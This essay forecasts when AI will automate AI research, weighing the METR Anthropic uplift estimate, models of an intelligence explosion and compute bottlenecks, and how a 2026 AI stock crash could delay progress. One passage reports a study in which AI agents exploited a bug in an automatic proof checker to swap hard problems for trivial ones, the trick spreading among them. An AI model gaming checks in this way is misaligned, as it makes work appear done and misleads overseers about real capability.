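The evidence fits a roughly twofold to fivefold labour uplift at Anthropic better than a tenfold one. Even a twofold uplift would be a large change from 2025 and would probably speed up overall progress noticeably, though people would still do much of the work that determines how fast research moves.

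### Six routes to a superhuman AI researcher

The AI Futures Project largely accepted METR's central estimate. The project's November update uses six methods to forecast a superhuman AI researcher, which could replace a company's whole research staff.

| Method | What it extends | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | The recent pace of improvement in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
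| Labour uplift | The uplift that staff report | mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| Uplift per index point | The growing gain in uplift from each point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model | The effect of automated software research on itself | some time in 2027 |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | The project's full model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

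The research taste method uses a straight line, which assumes that AI keeps improving at its recent, faster pace and gets no further boost from automation. The two dates differ because only one allows for uncertainty in the method's settings. The labour uplift method fits an exponential curve to staff reports. Lifland and colleagues think the curve may be too cautious and the staff reports too optimistic.

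For the automation method, the group used a chart showing how much of Anthropic's research and development AI does, and with how much human help. Neither this method nor the labour uplift method accounts for automation speeding up progress, so both could underestimate the pace. But companies automate the easiest tasks first, so the last few percent of the work could take much longer to automate than expected from the trend.

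The fourth method extends a recent pattern in which each new point on the capability index seems to add more uplift than the one before. This gives December 2027 if the staff reports are accurate. It gives July 2027 if AI contributed almost nothing a year ago, because the whole speed-up would then have happened within twelve months. Davidson's model predicts superintelligence in about a year only if software improvements can drive an intelligence explosion by themselves, so the 2027 dates also depend on that condition.

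The filtered model starts with the AI Futures Model, which simulates many possible futures, each with its own assumptions about quantities such as the value of experiments and the difficulty of automating code. The group kept only the futures in which AI speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026. In half of those, a superhuman AI researcher arrives by February 2027, less than three months away. In the typical future in this set, AI already matched the median human researcher's research taste in September 2026. When the group also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the dates moved later, because the speed-up grew more slowly between May and November than in most of the futures the group had first kept.

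The forecast's assumption about research taste is its least convincing part. Designing evaluations requires research taste, and models did poorly at it in METR's November tests.

An error in the starting level would matter more than an error in the pace. By the research taste method, AI would cover the remaining distance in about ten months. If progress were 1.4 times the historical rate instead of 1.9, that would take about 14 months, and the date would slip only to around the end of 2027. But if AI's research taste is much further behind than the method assumes, the distance is longer, and there is no good measurement of its length.

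### Why the earlier model was surprised

In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the project's model, the most aggressive one, gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7x or more by November. The group has not settled what caused the error. Its preliminary analysis considered both wrong settings and flaws in the model's structure.

The model's treatment of partial automation is probably part of the answer. The AI Futures Project had rebuilt the model in December 2025 with smaller research speed-ups before the full automation of coding, which was a major reason its forecast dates moved later. In August the group added a new way to estimate when full coding automation would arrive. It worked out how quickly the extra speed that AI gives programmers was doubling, and extended the trend. Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation was still November 2027. A speed-up of 1.7 a whole year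 before that date required either much faster automation of coding or much larger benefits from automating only some of the work.

Others were surprised too. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. When a measurement differs this much from what a model predicts, either the measurement or the model could be wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster initially sees a 4% chance that the true speed-up is 1.7 or more, and that METR would report such a figure 80% of the time if it were true and 10% of the time if it were false. After reading the report, the forecaster should put the chance at 25%. If METR's false-positive rate were 2% instead of 10%, the chance would be about 63%.

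The update depends heavily on how reliable METR's estimate is, and most of the evidence that would settle this is redacted. Lifland and colleagues call the report their biggest single source. They use it to set the pace in the research taste method and the filter in the full model, and those two produce most of the earliest dates. Without it, the automation chart and the staff reports would still give dates of late 2027 and mid-2028. But both also come from Anthropic, and the staff reports are the least reliable figures.

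Forecasters who trust the report have good reason to expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 or 2028. Those who give more weight to Google DeepMind's steady index, OpenAI's survey and the missing data on experiment compute can accept that AI is speeding up research and still expect full automation to take several more years. A similar assessment at a second company would help show which view is more likely to be right, especially if it measured experiment compute and outsiders could publish the results.

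## Whether automated research would lead quickly to superintelligence

A company with a superhuman AI researcher could do without its human research staff, but it would not yet have superintelligence. It would reach superintelligence quickly only if AI progress kept accelerating once AI did the research, and if the resulting systems also excelled in fields that have little to do with AI research.

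METR's report on Anthropic is better evidence about when AI will automate AI research than about what would follow. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, now expects full automation much sooner, but has only moderately raised his estimate of the chance of an intelligence explosion. He thinks it "could go either way".

### The feedback loop in three stages

Davidson divides the loop into three stages. Better AI gives a company more research labour, more labour gives more total research effort, and more effort gives better AI. If the whole loop is strong enough, progress accelerates even with a fixed stock of chips.

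Improvements in AI have increased the research labour it supplies by much more than Davidson expected. A moderate rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined benchmark score that METR used, came with a large rise in that labour.

The loop may still be too weak to sustain itself. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues calculated how strong it would have to be in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (September 2026). In the past, a 2.7-fold increase in effective compute has raised a model's score by about 6.5 points. For the loop to sustain itself, a gain of 6.5 points must also increase research effort about 2.7-fold, or roughly 15% per point. The calculation assumes that algorithms improve in step with research effort, as they roughly have so far.

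The score rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's staff reported in April 2026 that AI made them four times as productive. Even at face value, that is a gain of only about 9% per point, and a gain of 15% per point would have required them to become more than nine times as productive. Research effort also depends on more than labour. If compute for experiments matters equally, four times the labour only doubles total effort, a gain of about 4% per point. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to rise, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

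Davidson changed his mind less about the link from labour to total effort. Progress at Anthropic roughly doubled even though, on his reading of the report, only labour had sped up. This counts against the view that a fixed supply of chips makes extra labour nearly useless. But METR did not rule out that Anthropic had also given its researchers more chips for experiments, and a chip shortage could still appear later.

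Research effort seems to improve AI slightly more than before, because part of the recent progress came from productive new methods such as reinforcement learning. If AI did not cause the speed-up, these methods are a more likely explanation. But companies cannot repeat the rapid early expansion of reinforcement learning.

### A simple model of acceleration

Suppose that the hardware is fixed and AI does all the research, so that research speed is proportional to software efficiency. Let *r* be the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Then:

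software efficiency ∝ (cumulative research effort)ʳ

To double efficiency, cumulative effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before, but the AI researchers now work twice as fast. Dividing the extra work by the extra speed gives the change in time:

time for a doubling = 2^(1/r − 1) × time for the previous doubling

If *r* is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time. Successive doublings get faster if *r* is above 1 and slower if it is below 1. In the table, the first doubling takes three months.

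| *r* | Each doubling, compared with the last | Five doublings (32-fold) | Ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 30 months | 13 years |
| 1 | the same | 15 months | 30 months |
| 1.07 | 4% shorter | 14 months | 25 months |
| 1.5 | 21% shorter | 10 months | 13 months |

A low *r* slows progress much less over five doublings than over ten. Even if *r* were 0.7, five doublings would take two and a half years and make software 32 times as efficient.

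The starting speed matters just as much. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, efficiency doubles about every seven and a half months. A first doubling of three months therefore assumes that automation has already made software progress two and a half times as fast. If the first doubling took six months instead, all the times in the last two columns would be twice as long.

### What researchers know about r

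*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, 2025) puts *r* between 1 and 4. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares that range with a new estimate and several others. These include estimates from a 2024 study of computer chess by Ege Erdil and colleagues, Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025), and Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025).

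| Estimate | Central value of *r* | Range | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | none given | 1–4 | several areas of AI |
| Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | computer chess |
| Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | computer vision |
| Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | computer vision |
| Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | language models |
| Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | mainly the computation needed to run language models |

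Most of the central values are above 1, but all except one of the ranges reach down to 1 or below it.

Tadepalli's estimate of *r* depends heavily on how fast efficiency is assumed to grow. He estimates that AI models need about 2.5 times less computation each year for the same performance, while research staff at leading companies has grown about 2.4-fold a year. Dividing the logarithm of the first rate by the logarithm of the second gives an *r* of 1.07. If efficiency had grown only twofold a year, *r* would be about 0.8, and if it had grown threefold, about 1.3. Published estimates of efficiency growth span a much wider range than twofold to threefold.

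He also objects that the simple model treats many weak researchers as a perfect substitute for one good one. Taken literally, the model implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency, which is how much research a chip can do on tasks that AI has mastered, from capability, which is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. An intelligence explosion needs both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks ever faster but must still wait for people to do the rest. AI that improves only in capability can take on more tasks, but it has to spread the same computing power across them.

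In Tadepalli's simulations, both improved fast enough 49% of the time, and efficiency was usually the weaker of the two. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth, but in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. He warns that the 49% only summarizes the published evidence and is not a forecast.

His estimate of capability is probably too high. It relies on METR's time horizons and implies that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the research work left to people. But that figure comes from the mix of long and short tasks in METR's test set. Real research programmes include much longer tasks, so each doubling may automate less of what remains.

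Ho and Whitfill argue that all such estimates rest on weak data and doubtful models, and that only targeted experiments will improve them much. Every estimate also comes from a period when people did most of the research.

### Whether experiments would hold AI researchers back

The simple model leaves out the computing power needed to run experiments. In economics, the elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. If it is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra chips, but if it is above one, enough research labour can make up for any shortage of chips.

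Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute from how AI companies' mix of staff and computing power changed with wages and chip prices. In their main model, labour replaces compute easily. In another version, which allows for the growing size of experiments on frontier models, the elasticity is close to zero. The two versions support opposite conclusions about an intelligence explosion, and the data are too limited to choose between them.

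Rapid acceleration is also less likely in a middle case where labour and experiment compute matter equally, as Cotra assumes. If labour doubles and compute stays fixed, research speeds up only 1.4 times. The time for each doubling of efficiency then changes by a factor of 2^(1/r − 1/2), so progress accelerates only if *r* is above 2. None of the central values in the table is that high. At *r* = 1.5, five doublings would take about 19 months instead of 10, and each would take longer than the last.

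Automated researchers could partly overcome this limit by getting more from each experiment. *When Decades Become Days*, an essay on the blog Second Thoughts, explains how such gains might produce the 2,500-fold speed-up at the end of *AI 2027*. The AIs might choose experiments ten times better, learn five times as much from each, avoid the bugs that waste half of them, and use 1/25 as much computing power per experiment. These gains multiply to 2,500, but the essay points out that any one would be a remarkable achievement.

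Smaller gains seem much more likely. Good researchers already stop failing experiments early and test ideas on small models first. An AI that watched every run could do both more consistently, but it could not learn from a small model how a method would work on a large one if the method behaves differently at the two sizes.

In an intelligence explosion driven only by software, training runs would stay the same size, so the computing power needed for each experiment at that scale would stop growing. The company still could not run more of these experiments, unless better algorithms allowed smaller tests to replace the full-size ones.

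Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies give randomly chosen teams extra researchers or extra computing power and compare the results. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the staff, twice the chips, or both. Until someone collects this evidence, the need for computing power to run experiments remains one of the best reasons to doubt that fully automating AI research would bring superintelligence within months.

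### Algorithms that need larger training runs

Some algorithms help only when developers train very large models. In research discussed by Cunningham and colleagues, Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that pretraining algorithms improved about 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold a year for frontier models. Some of the apparent progress in algorithms therefore depended on growth in training compute.

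Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme case with a formula in which ability equals training compute multiplied by either algorithm quality or training compute, whichever is smaller. With training compute of 100, improving the algorithms from 50 to 100 raises ability from 5,000 to 10,000. Improving them from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing until the company has more chips, so even a brilliant automated researcher would soon be unable to raise ability through better algorithms alone.

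The history may exaggerate the problem, though. Companies expected to have more chips every year, so their researchers had good reason to look for methods that worked well at the next scale. Cunningham and colleagues accept that this could explain some of the pattern. With a fixed supply of chips, researchers would look for other methods, but nobody knows how many such methods exist.

The supply of chips would not be fixed either. The computing power of the world's AI chips has been more than doubling each year, and growth at that rate would support some larger training runs during an intelligence explosion lasting a year or two. Davidson also counts METR's finding of no obvious bottleneck as evidence against the problem, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding.

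### How long acceleration could last

At *r* = 1.5, the simple model reaches infinite efficiency after about 14.5 months, which cannot happen in the real world. Growth of this kind, which speeds up as the quantity gets larger, is called hyperbolic. Genewein and colleagues cite the philosopher David Thorstad's point that sustained hyperbolic growth is a strong assumption. In finite systems, growth usually slows long before the mathematical limit, producing an S-shaped curve.

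This is a good argument against unlimited acceleration, but superintelligence may need only a limited amount. Ten doublings of efficiency would equal about three years of AI progress at the recent rate, with effective compute growing tenfold a year. Critics would have to show that acceleration would stop before then.

Falling research productivity is one reason automated research might not lead quickly to superintelligence. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that keeping computer chips improving at their historical rate took about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. Genewein and colleagues reply that a company could run 18 times as many automated researchers within hours by taking chips from other work, or within weeks by installing new ones.

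That reply is less reassuring than it sounds, because the 18-fold increase covered several decades of progress. AI researchers who compressed those decades into a year would use up the easy ideas just as quickly, and would then need further large increases. The parameter *r* measures whether better software could keep supplying those increases, so the estimates above already account for research getting harder.

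The estimates do not capture a sudden change in *r*. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help with some parts of model training much more than others, which could cause temporary "growth spurts". If two necessary processes each account for half the cost of training, and AI makes one free but cannot improve the other, training becomes only twice as efficient. Limited room for improvement within a process has a similar effect. For example, if the code that runs calculations on a chip already uses half of the chip's capacity, better code can at most double the speed.

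Poor tests could also end a spurt. In a 2026 study that Genewein and colleagues describe, a group of AI agents tried to prove mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly through the group. Some agents objected and tried to alert the organisers, but they had no way to stop the cheating. The same could happen on a larger scale in automated AI research, because AI systems that optimise against a faulty test can seem to improve without becoming more capable.

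Davidson and Houlden guessed in 2025 that a software intelligence explosion would have about a 60% chance of fitting more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance of fitting in more than ten. The new evidence on labour would probably raise these numbers slightly. By contrast, Cotra points out that if the acceleration at Anthropic compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

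### From AI research to every other field

Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from AGI to superintelligence. Companies could keep increasing computing power and data, researchers could discover a new kind of AI, large groups of AIs could become superintelligent together, or AI could repeatedly improve itself. The routes can run in parallel, and progress on one can help the others. A superhuman AI researcher would contribute most directly to self-improvement and the search for a new kind of AI.

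The group route needs the least further progress. Forethought, the research organisation that published Davidson and Houlden's work, gives the example of 30,000 AIs at the level of top experts, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. In one year, they would do as much thinking as 900,000 people. Under Genewein and colleagues' definition, a superintelligence must outperform tens of thousands of experts working for ten years. Thirty thousand experts would put in 300,000 years of work, a third of what the AIs would do in one year.

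But the AIs in this example are top experts in AI research, and the definition covers nearly every field. Running more copies of them would not add expertise in the other fields. Copies of one model may also share the same blind spots. Genewein and colleagues note that today's groups of AI agents gain mostly from working in parallel, and much less from specialisation.

Genewein and colleagues also list seven frictions that could slow or stop the step to superintelligence, each with something that might ease it.

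| Friction | Why it could slow progress | What might ease it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Good new training text runs short | Simulations, AI-generated data and learning by trial and error |
| Money and resources | Investment, chips and energy cannot keep growing | Revenue from AI and more efficient systems |
| Limits of neural networks | Present methods may not reach even AGI | New methods, perhaps found with AI's help |
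| Harder research | The easy discoveries run out | More capable and cheaper AI researchers |
| Abstraction | AI trained on human ideas may not form new concepts | Large groups of AIs, or learning directly from the world |
| Evaluation | Nobody knows how to measure general ability far above the human level | Tests built by AI, or open-ended goals such as scientific discovery |
| Deliberate slowdown | Accidents, misuse or public opposition lead to limits | Competition between companies and between countries |

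If superhuman AI researchers had the same weaknesses as today's systems, they would help least with the problems of abstraction and evaluation. To explain the abstraction problem, Genewein and colleagues imagine a modern model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only science from before Newton. They doubt that it could arrive at general relativity, since it would lack calculus and the idea of universal gravitation. If so, AI could become extremely good at using human concepts without being able to replace them with better ones.

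The thought experiment is suggestive, but no single human scientist made that progress either. It took a whole society centuries, with the help of new instruments and observations. A fairer test would give the AI telescopes, laboratories and time to learn from them. The example is therefore stronger evidence that AI needs contact with the physical world than that its intelligence has a fixed limit.

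Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad abilities, which matter to the rest of the economy. AI needs only the narrow ones to improve itself. It could therefore improve quickly at mathematics, programming and optimisation but slowly at managing a company or treating patients. They think this narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one.

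Lifland has argued that the gap would close. *When Decades Become Days* reports that he expects large software projects to teach AI to notice when an approach is failing and to plan under uncertainty, and that he thinks these skills will carry over to other work. This is plausible for planning but less convincing for skills that depend on knowledge of people or institutions, which even a very large software project teaches only in part.

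Narrow progress could also produce a broad breakthrough. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that an AI working to raise benchmark scores might discover algorithms that learn from far fewer examples and keep learning while in use. Doctors show that this is possible, since they become competent after seeing thousands of patients, not billions. Such a discovery would do more to extend superhuman ability to other fields than many further gains in programming.

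### Fields that depend on slow experiments or people

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to speed up research most in mathematics, computer science and computational biology, where reasoning or simulation can replace much of the laboratory work. They expect smaller gains in particle physics and drug development, which need slow or expensive experiments. Even so, they think AI could produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade.

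Slow experiments limit what a superintelligence could achieve more than they limit whether one could exist. Human biologists also have to wait for cells to grow and for patients to respond to drugs. An AI that drew better conclusions from the existing data and chose better experiments would already be a better biologist than they are, even if it had to wait just as long for results and had not yet cured a disease.

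The delay matters more if the AI needs those results to learn. Waymo has spent many years testing self-driving cars on real roads and fixing the problems it found. In San Francisco, it rented a car park beside two apartment buildings, and the idle cars began honking at one another at night. Nobody on the development team seems to have foreseen this. *When Decades Become Days* uses the example to question whether AI could become superhuman at everything inside a laboratory, with little real-world feedback or help from experts in other fields.

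Business strategy, diplomacy and teaching raise similar difficulties. Feedback on a business strategy is slow, and a company can't rerun the same years with a different strategy. Records of past decisions help, but they rarely show what would have happened otherwise. AI companies could simulate customers or negotiators, but a model trained on these simulations might learn to exploit their mistakes.

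People learn these skills under the same conditions, and many never learn them well. An AI could read far more cases than any person and would have millions of conversations with users to learn from. It might therefore need less feedback to beat the best human strategist than to become perfect. But developers would have trouble knowing when they had succeeded, because no quick test can distinguish an excellent long-term strategy from one that only sounds good.

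### How much acceleration a 2030 date needs

Superintelligence by the end of 2030 may not require an intelligence explosion. Davidson expects fully automated research to make AI progress two to three times as fast, even if it doesn't accelerate further. That may be too low, since METR's estimate of the speedup at Anthropic is already about twofold and people still do much of the company's research.

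Forethought compares three years of AI progress to the gap between GPT-3.5 and o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. If AI already matched top experts in every part of AI research, Forethought expects that another gain of that size would produce systems that are significantly superhuman in many broad domains. At two to three times the old pace, that gain would take 12 to 18 months. If a superhuman AI researcher existed at the end of 2028, such systems would follow between the end of 2029 and mid-2030.

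If superintelligence, under the stricter definitions, required six years' worth of progress, reaching it at the same steady pace would take two to three years. Automation at the end of 2027 would still be early enough for superintelligence by the end of 2030, but automation at the end of 2028 would be early enough only at the fastest pace in Davidson's range. With automation at the end of 2029, even three years' worth of progress would fit into 2030 only at that fastest pace, and six years' worth would require the pace to increase beyond it.

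These dates assume that every important ability will improve along with general progress in AI. A system could be far ahead of people in science and engineering by 2030 and still be no better than a good executive at running a company. Patel's milestone, AI at least as good as the best experts in every field, would then not be reached until AI matched them in the field where its progress was slowest.

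## How a financial crash could slow AI development

All of these forecasts assume that someone keeps paying for more chips. In November 2026 investors sold AI shares heavily, partly because they doubted that the industry could finance and build all the data centres it had planned. A crash would slow AI development gradually, over several years, because the chips already installed would keep running.

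### From share prices to missing chips

Falling share prices first make it more expensive for companies to raise money. A company that raises $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion gives up 1.6% of its shares. At half that valuation, it gives up 3.2%. Lenders also charge higher interest, because a company that can't easily sell shares is less likely to repay its loans.

Smaller cloud companies, often called neoclouds, would feel a financial crash early. They borrow to buy chips, then rent them to AI developers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a neocloud borrows $1 billion over four years for chips that earn $350 million a year after running costs. At 8% interest, it repays about $302 million a year and keeps $48 million. At 12%, it keeps only $21 million. If falling rents then cut its earnings after running costs by 30%, it loses $84 million a year. In this example, the fall in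 rents does more damage than the higher interest rate, though the two tend to happen together.

Companies next cut their orders, starting with sites where they have not begun to build. They can also save a lot at a late stage. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) puts chips and other equipment at around 80% of a data centre's cost, and most of that equipment is installed after the building is up. Cancelling a chip order reduces the number of chips within about a year, while cancelling a site takes two or three years to have that effect.

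The effects can outlast the crash. If makers of memory and other components respond by dropping their expansion plans, AI companies will face shortages when they want to grow again.

### The falls of November 2026

The worst day came on 5 November, two days after the US midterm elections. The S&P 500 fell 4.4%, and the Nasdaq entered a correction, a fall of at least 10% from its recent peak (Stanciuc, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, 2026). Investors feared that the Democrats' victory would slow the construction of data centres, which many voters wanted to limit. They also worried about higher interest rates and about whether AI spending would pay off. *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (Reuters, in The Korea Times, 2026) cites an estimate by the bank UBS that pauses in construction could put at risk about 30% of the data-centre capacity due in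 the United States in 2028.

Shares in companies that rely on borrowing fell the most. Amazon and Alphabet lost 2–2.5% during the day, while the neocloud CoreWeave lost 12%. CoreWeave and its competitor Nebius had each lost at least half their value since early October, and the cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default reached a record.

Chip rents, which had risen in early 2026, also fell. In the autumn, multi-year rents for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips dropped 30–40% within weeks, according to the Chinese news site Ifeng's *Nvidia chip rents reportedly plunge by up to 40%* (2026). New US export controls had left more chips in the American market, while more expensive financing and delays in building data centres had reduced demand. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* suggests that some start-ups had rented more chips than they needed.

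Elon Musk confirmed that his company SpaceX had cut the prices it charges to rent small clusters of chips, but said that rents for the large clusters used in training were still rising. SpaceX benefits from high rents, so he has an interest in saying this. If he is right, the glut has not yet reached the hardware that matters most for building more capable models.

Sales of new chips had not fallen either. Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion in November, double that of a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). But customers had probably ordered most of those chips before share prices fell, so the figure is weak evidence of how the falls affected demand.

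Spending plans are still growing. Meta, Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon expect to invest $720–740 billion in 2026 (EconoTimes, *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending*, 2026). The research firm TrendForce expects nine American and Chinese cloud companies to spend $957 billion in 2026 and more than $1.5 trillion in 2027 (Telecompaper, *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*). Even without a crash, growth in the nine companies' spending would slow from 106% in 2026 to 60% in 2027.

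### Who could keep building

The largest technology companies could keep building the longest because they have profits from advertising, software and cloud services. But their planned spending now exceeds what those businesses bring in. The rating agency S&P Global Ratings expects Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX to invest over $1.3 trillion in 2027. It expects their free operating cash flow to be negative in 2026 and 2027 and to recover only by 2029, according to Sina's *Hyperscalers' AI infrastructure investment to exceed $1.3 trillion in 2027* (2026). To cover the gap, companies have to draw on savings, borrow or sell shares. In a crash, the richest could hold their spending steady but would struggle to keep raising it by half or more each year.

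OpenAI depends much more on outside money. It expects to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026, about 80% more than it had forecast, and another $40 billion in 2027 (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*). In the third quarter it had revenue of $10 billion and an operating loss of about $13.5 billion, counting staff pay in shares. It has given investors more time to join a $20 billion funding round, and it has no credit rating from the major agencies, which makes borrowing expensive.

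The 2027 forecast also assumes revenue will triple to about $105 billion. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). If revenue fell $20 billion short and costs stayed the same, OpenAI would need $60 billion instead of $40 billion. It has committed to spending $750 billion on computing through 2030, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026).

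Anthropic is in a stronger position. It listed its shares on 19 November and raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026), though Dina gives a figure above $100 billion. The shares closed 17% above their offer price on a day when US indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). Investors were still willing to fund an AI company, but at a lower price than expected. In October Tully had reported an expected valuation of $1.8–2 trillion, whereas Anthropic listed at $1.5 trillion and was worth $1.4 trillion by early December.

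Anthropic had $131 billion on hand even before the listing, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Customers' payments also cover its research computing. In the first half of 2026, it earned $16.3 billion and spent $9.7 billion on computing for research and $2.4 billion on computing for customers, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). Without new outside money, it could probably sustain that level of research, but it could not keep quadrupling its computing budget every year.

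A recession would threaten Anthropic more than a fall in share prices would, because businesses could cut their AI budgets while Anthropic still owed its suppliers. Tully counts $630 billion in computing contracts, of which $441 billion (70%) cannot be cancelled. That is more than six years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Customers can mostly cut their use or leave at short notice, and in June they had firmly committed to only about $10.8 billion of future purchases.

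Those contracts could also keep AI progress going in a crash, because Anthropic would have paid for the computing power and would have good reason to use it. Mowshowitz reads the company's listing document as a plan built around AI that improves itself, so research would probably be among the last things Anthropic cut. The contracts offer less protection where the supplier also needs loans, because a neocloud that runs out of money cannot finish a data centre.

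### What earlier busts left behind

Construction can continue for years after investors lose confidence. British railway shares peaked in 1845, but construction spending did not peak until 1847 because companies had already raised money and started work on the lines, many of which are still in use.

The telecoms bust after 2000 is a closer comparison. Phone and network companies had borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable, expecting internet traffic to grow even faster than it did. The Nasdaq Composite fell 78% between March 2000 and October 2002, and American telecoms companies roughly halved their capital spending. Global Crossing, which had built an international cable network, went bankrupt in 2002 with about $12 billion of debt. A Singaporean company bought 61.5% of the reorganised business for $250 million, and the cables stayed in use. Internet traffic kept growing throughout, and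 cheap capacity later helped companies that delivered video and other services online.

An AI crash could bankrupt the owners of data centres but leave the buildings and chips intact. New owners would have lower debts and could charge less to rent out the chips. A well-funded AI developer might then get more computing power in the first year of a crash than it would have had without one.

The comparison with fibre is weaker over a longer period, because chips go out of date much faster. Cable laid in 2000 could carry far more traffic years later once its owners replaced the equipment at each end, but a chip can't be upgraded in this way. Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar doubles every two and a half years. At that rate, a chip bought in 2027 would do a quarter as much work per dollar as a new one in 2032. Telecoms companies had also built far more than they needed, which gave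 internet companies years of spare capacity. AI developers have been doubling or tripling their use of computing power each year, so they would fill spare data centres much sooner.

### Four years without growth in spending

The growth factors that Genewein and colleagues use (1.5 for chips, 2.5 for spending and 3 for algorithms) give a rough size for the delay. At that pace, effective compute grows about 16,000-fold over the four years to the end of 2030. If spending stays flat, the 2.5 becomes 1:

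(1.5 × 1 × 3)⁴ ≈ 410

At the old pace, effective compute would grow 410-fold in about two and a half years rather than four. A four-year freeze in spending would therefore set progress back by about a year and a half by the end of 2030. The delay is fairly short because flat spending still buys new chips every year, and the chips and algorithms keep improving.

The weak point is the assumption that algorithms would improve as fast as before, even with fewer chips for experiments. Cotra's formula treats research effort as the square root of the product of labour and experiment compute. Research staff at leading companies has grown about 2.4-fold a year. If experiment compute has grown 3.75-fold a year (1.5 × 2.5), research effort has grown threefold, the same rate as algorithmic efficiency. With spending frozen, experiment compute would grow only 1.5-fold a year and research effort 1.9-fold.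 If companies also stopped hiring, research effort would grow only 1.2-fold. The last two rows of the table assume that algorithmic progress would slow to match.

| Scenario, 2027 to 2030 | Growth in effective compute | Years of progress at the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| Spending grows 2.5-fold a year | 16,000-fold | 4 |
| Spending grows 1.6-fold a year, TrendForce's rate for 2027 | 2,700-fold | 3.3 |
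| Spending grows 2.5-fold for two years, then stays flat | 2,600-fold | 3.2 |
| Spending stays flat | 410-fold | 2.5 |
| Spending halves at once, then stays flat | 205-fold | 2.2 |
| Spending stays flat and algorithms slow down | 66-fold | 1.7 |
| The same, and companies stop hiring | 11-fold | 1.0 |

The last two rows are probably too pessimistic. Algorithmic progress would not slow immediately, since researchers would still have untested ideas and results from earlier experiments to build on. The staff figures also leave out research done by AI. But 80,000 Hours reaches a similar range using a different method. It estimates that if growth in computing power and in the research workforce both slowed dramatically, two years' worth of progress could take five to seven years. At that rate, four calendar years would bring 1.1 to 1.6 years of progress.

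The second row may be the fairest baseline, because spending growth is already slowing. Against it, a complete freeze in spending causes a delay of about ten months if algorithms keep improving at the same pace, and about a year and a half if their progress slows. Halving the budget adds only a few months to the delay from a freeze, so a long stagnation would delay AI more than a single sharp cut.

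### If automated research is close, and if it needs bigger clusters

Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. If they are right, a crash might barely slow AI development, since companies have already installed or ordered most of the chips such a system would use. A crash in early 2027 would mainly reduce deliveries in 2028 and 2029. By then, automated researchers might be improving algorithms fast enough to make up for the missing chips. Investors who saw this would also have a strong reason to start lending again.

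This argument assumes that software can drive rapid progress on a nearly fixed stock of chips, which is uncertain. Some algorithms help only in larger training runs, and a spending freeze would slow the growth of raw computing power most. Over four years, it would grow only fivefold instead of almost 200-fold. As an invented example, suppose the decisive system needs a training run with 30 times the raw computing power of today's largest. Companies could run it in mid-2029 at the old pace, but not until 2035 if spending were frozen.

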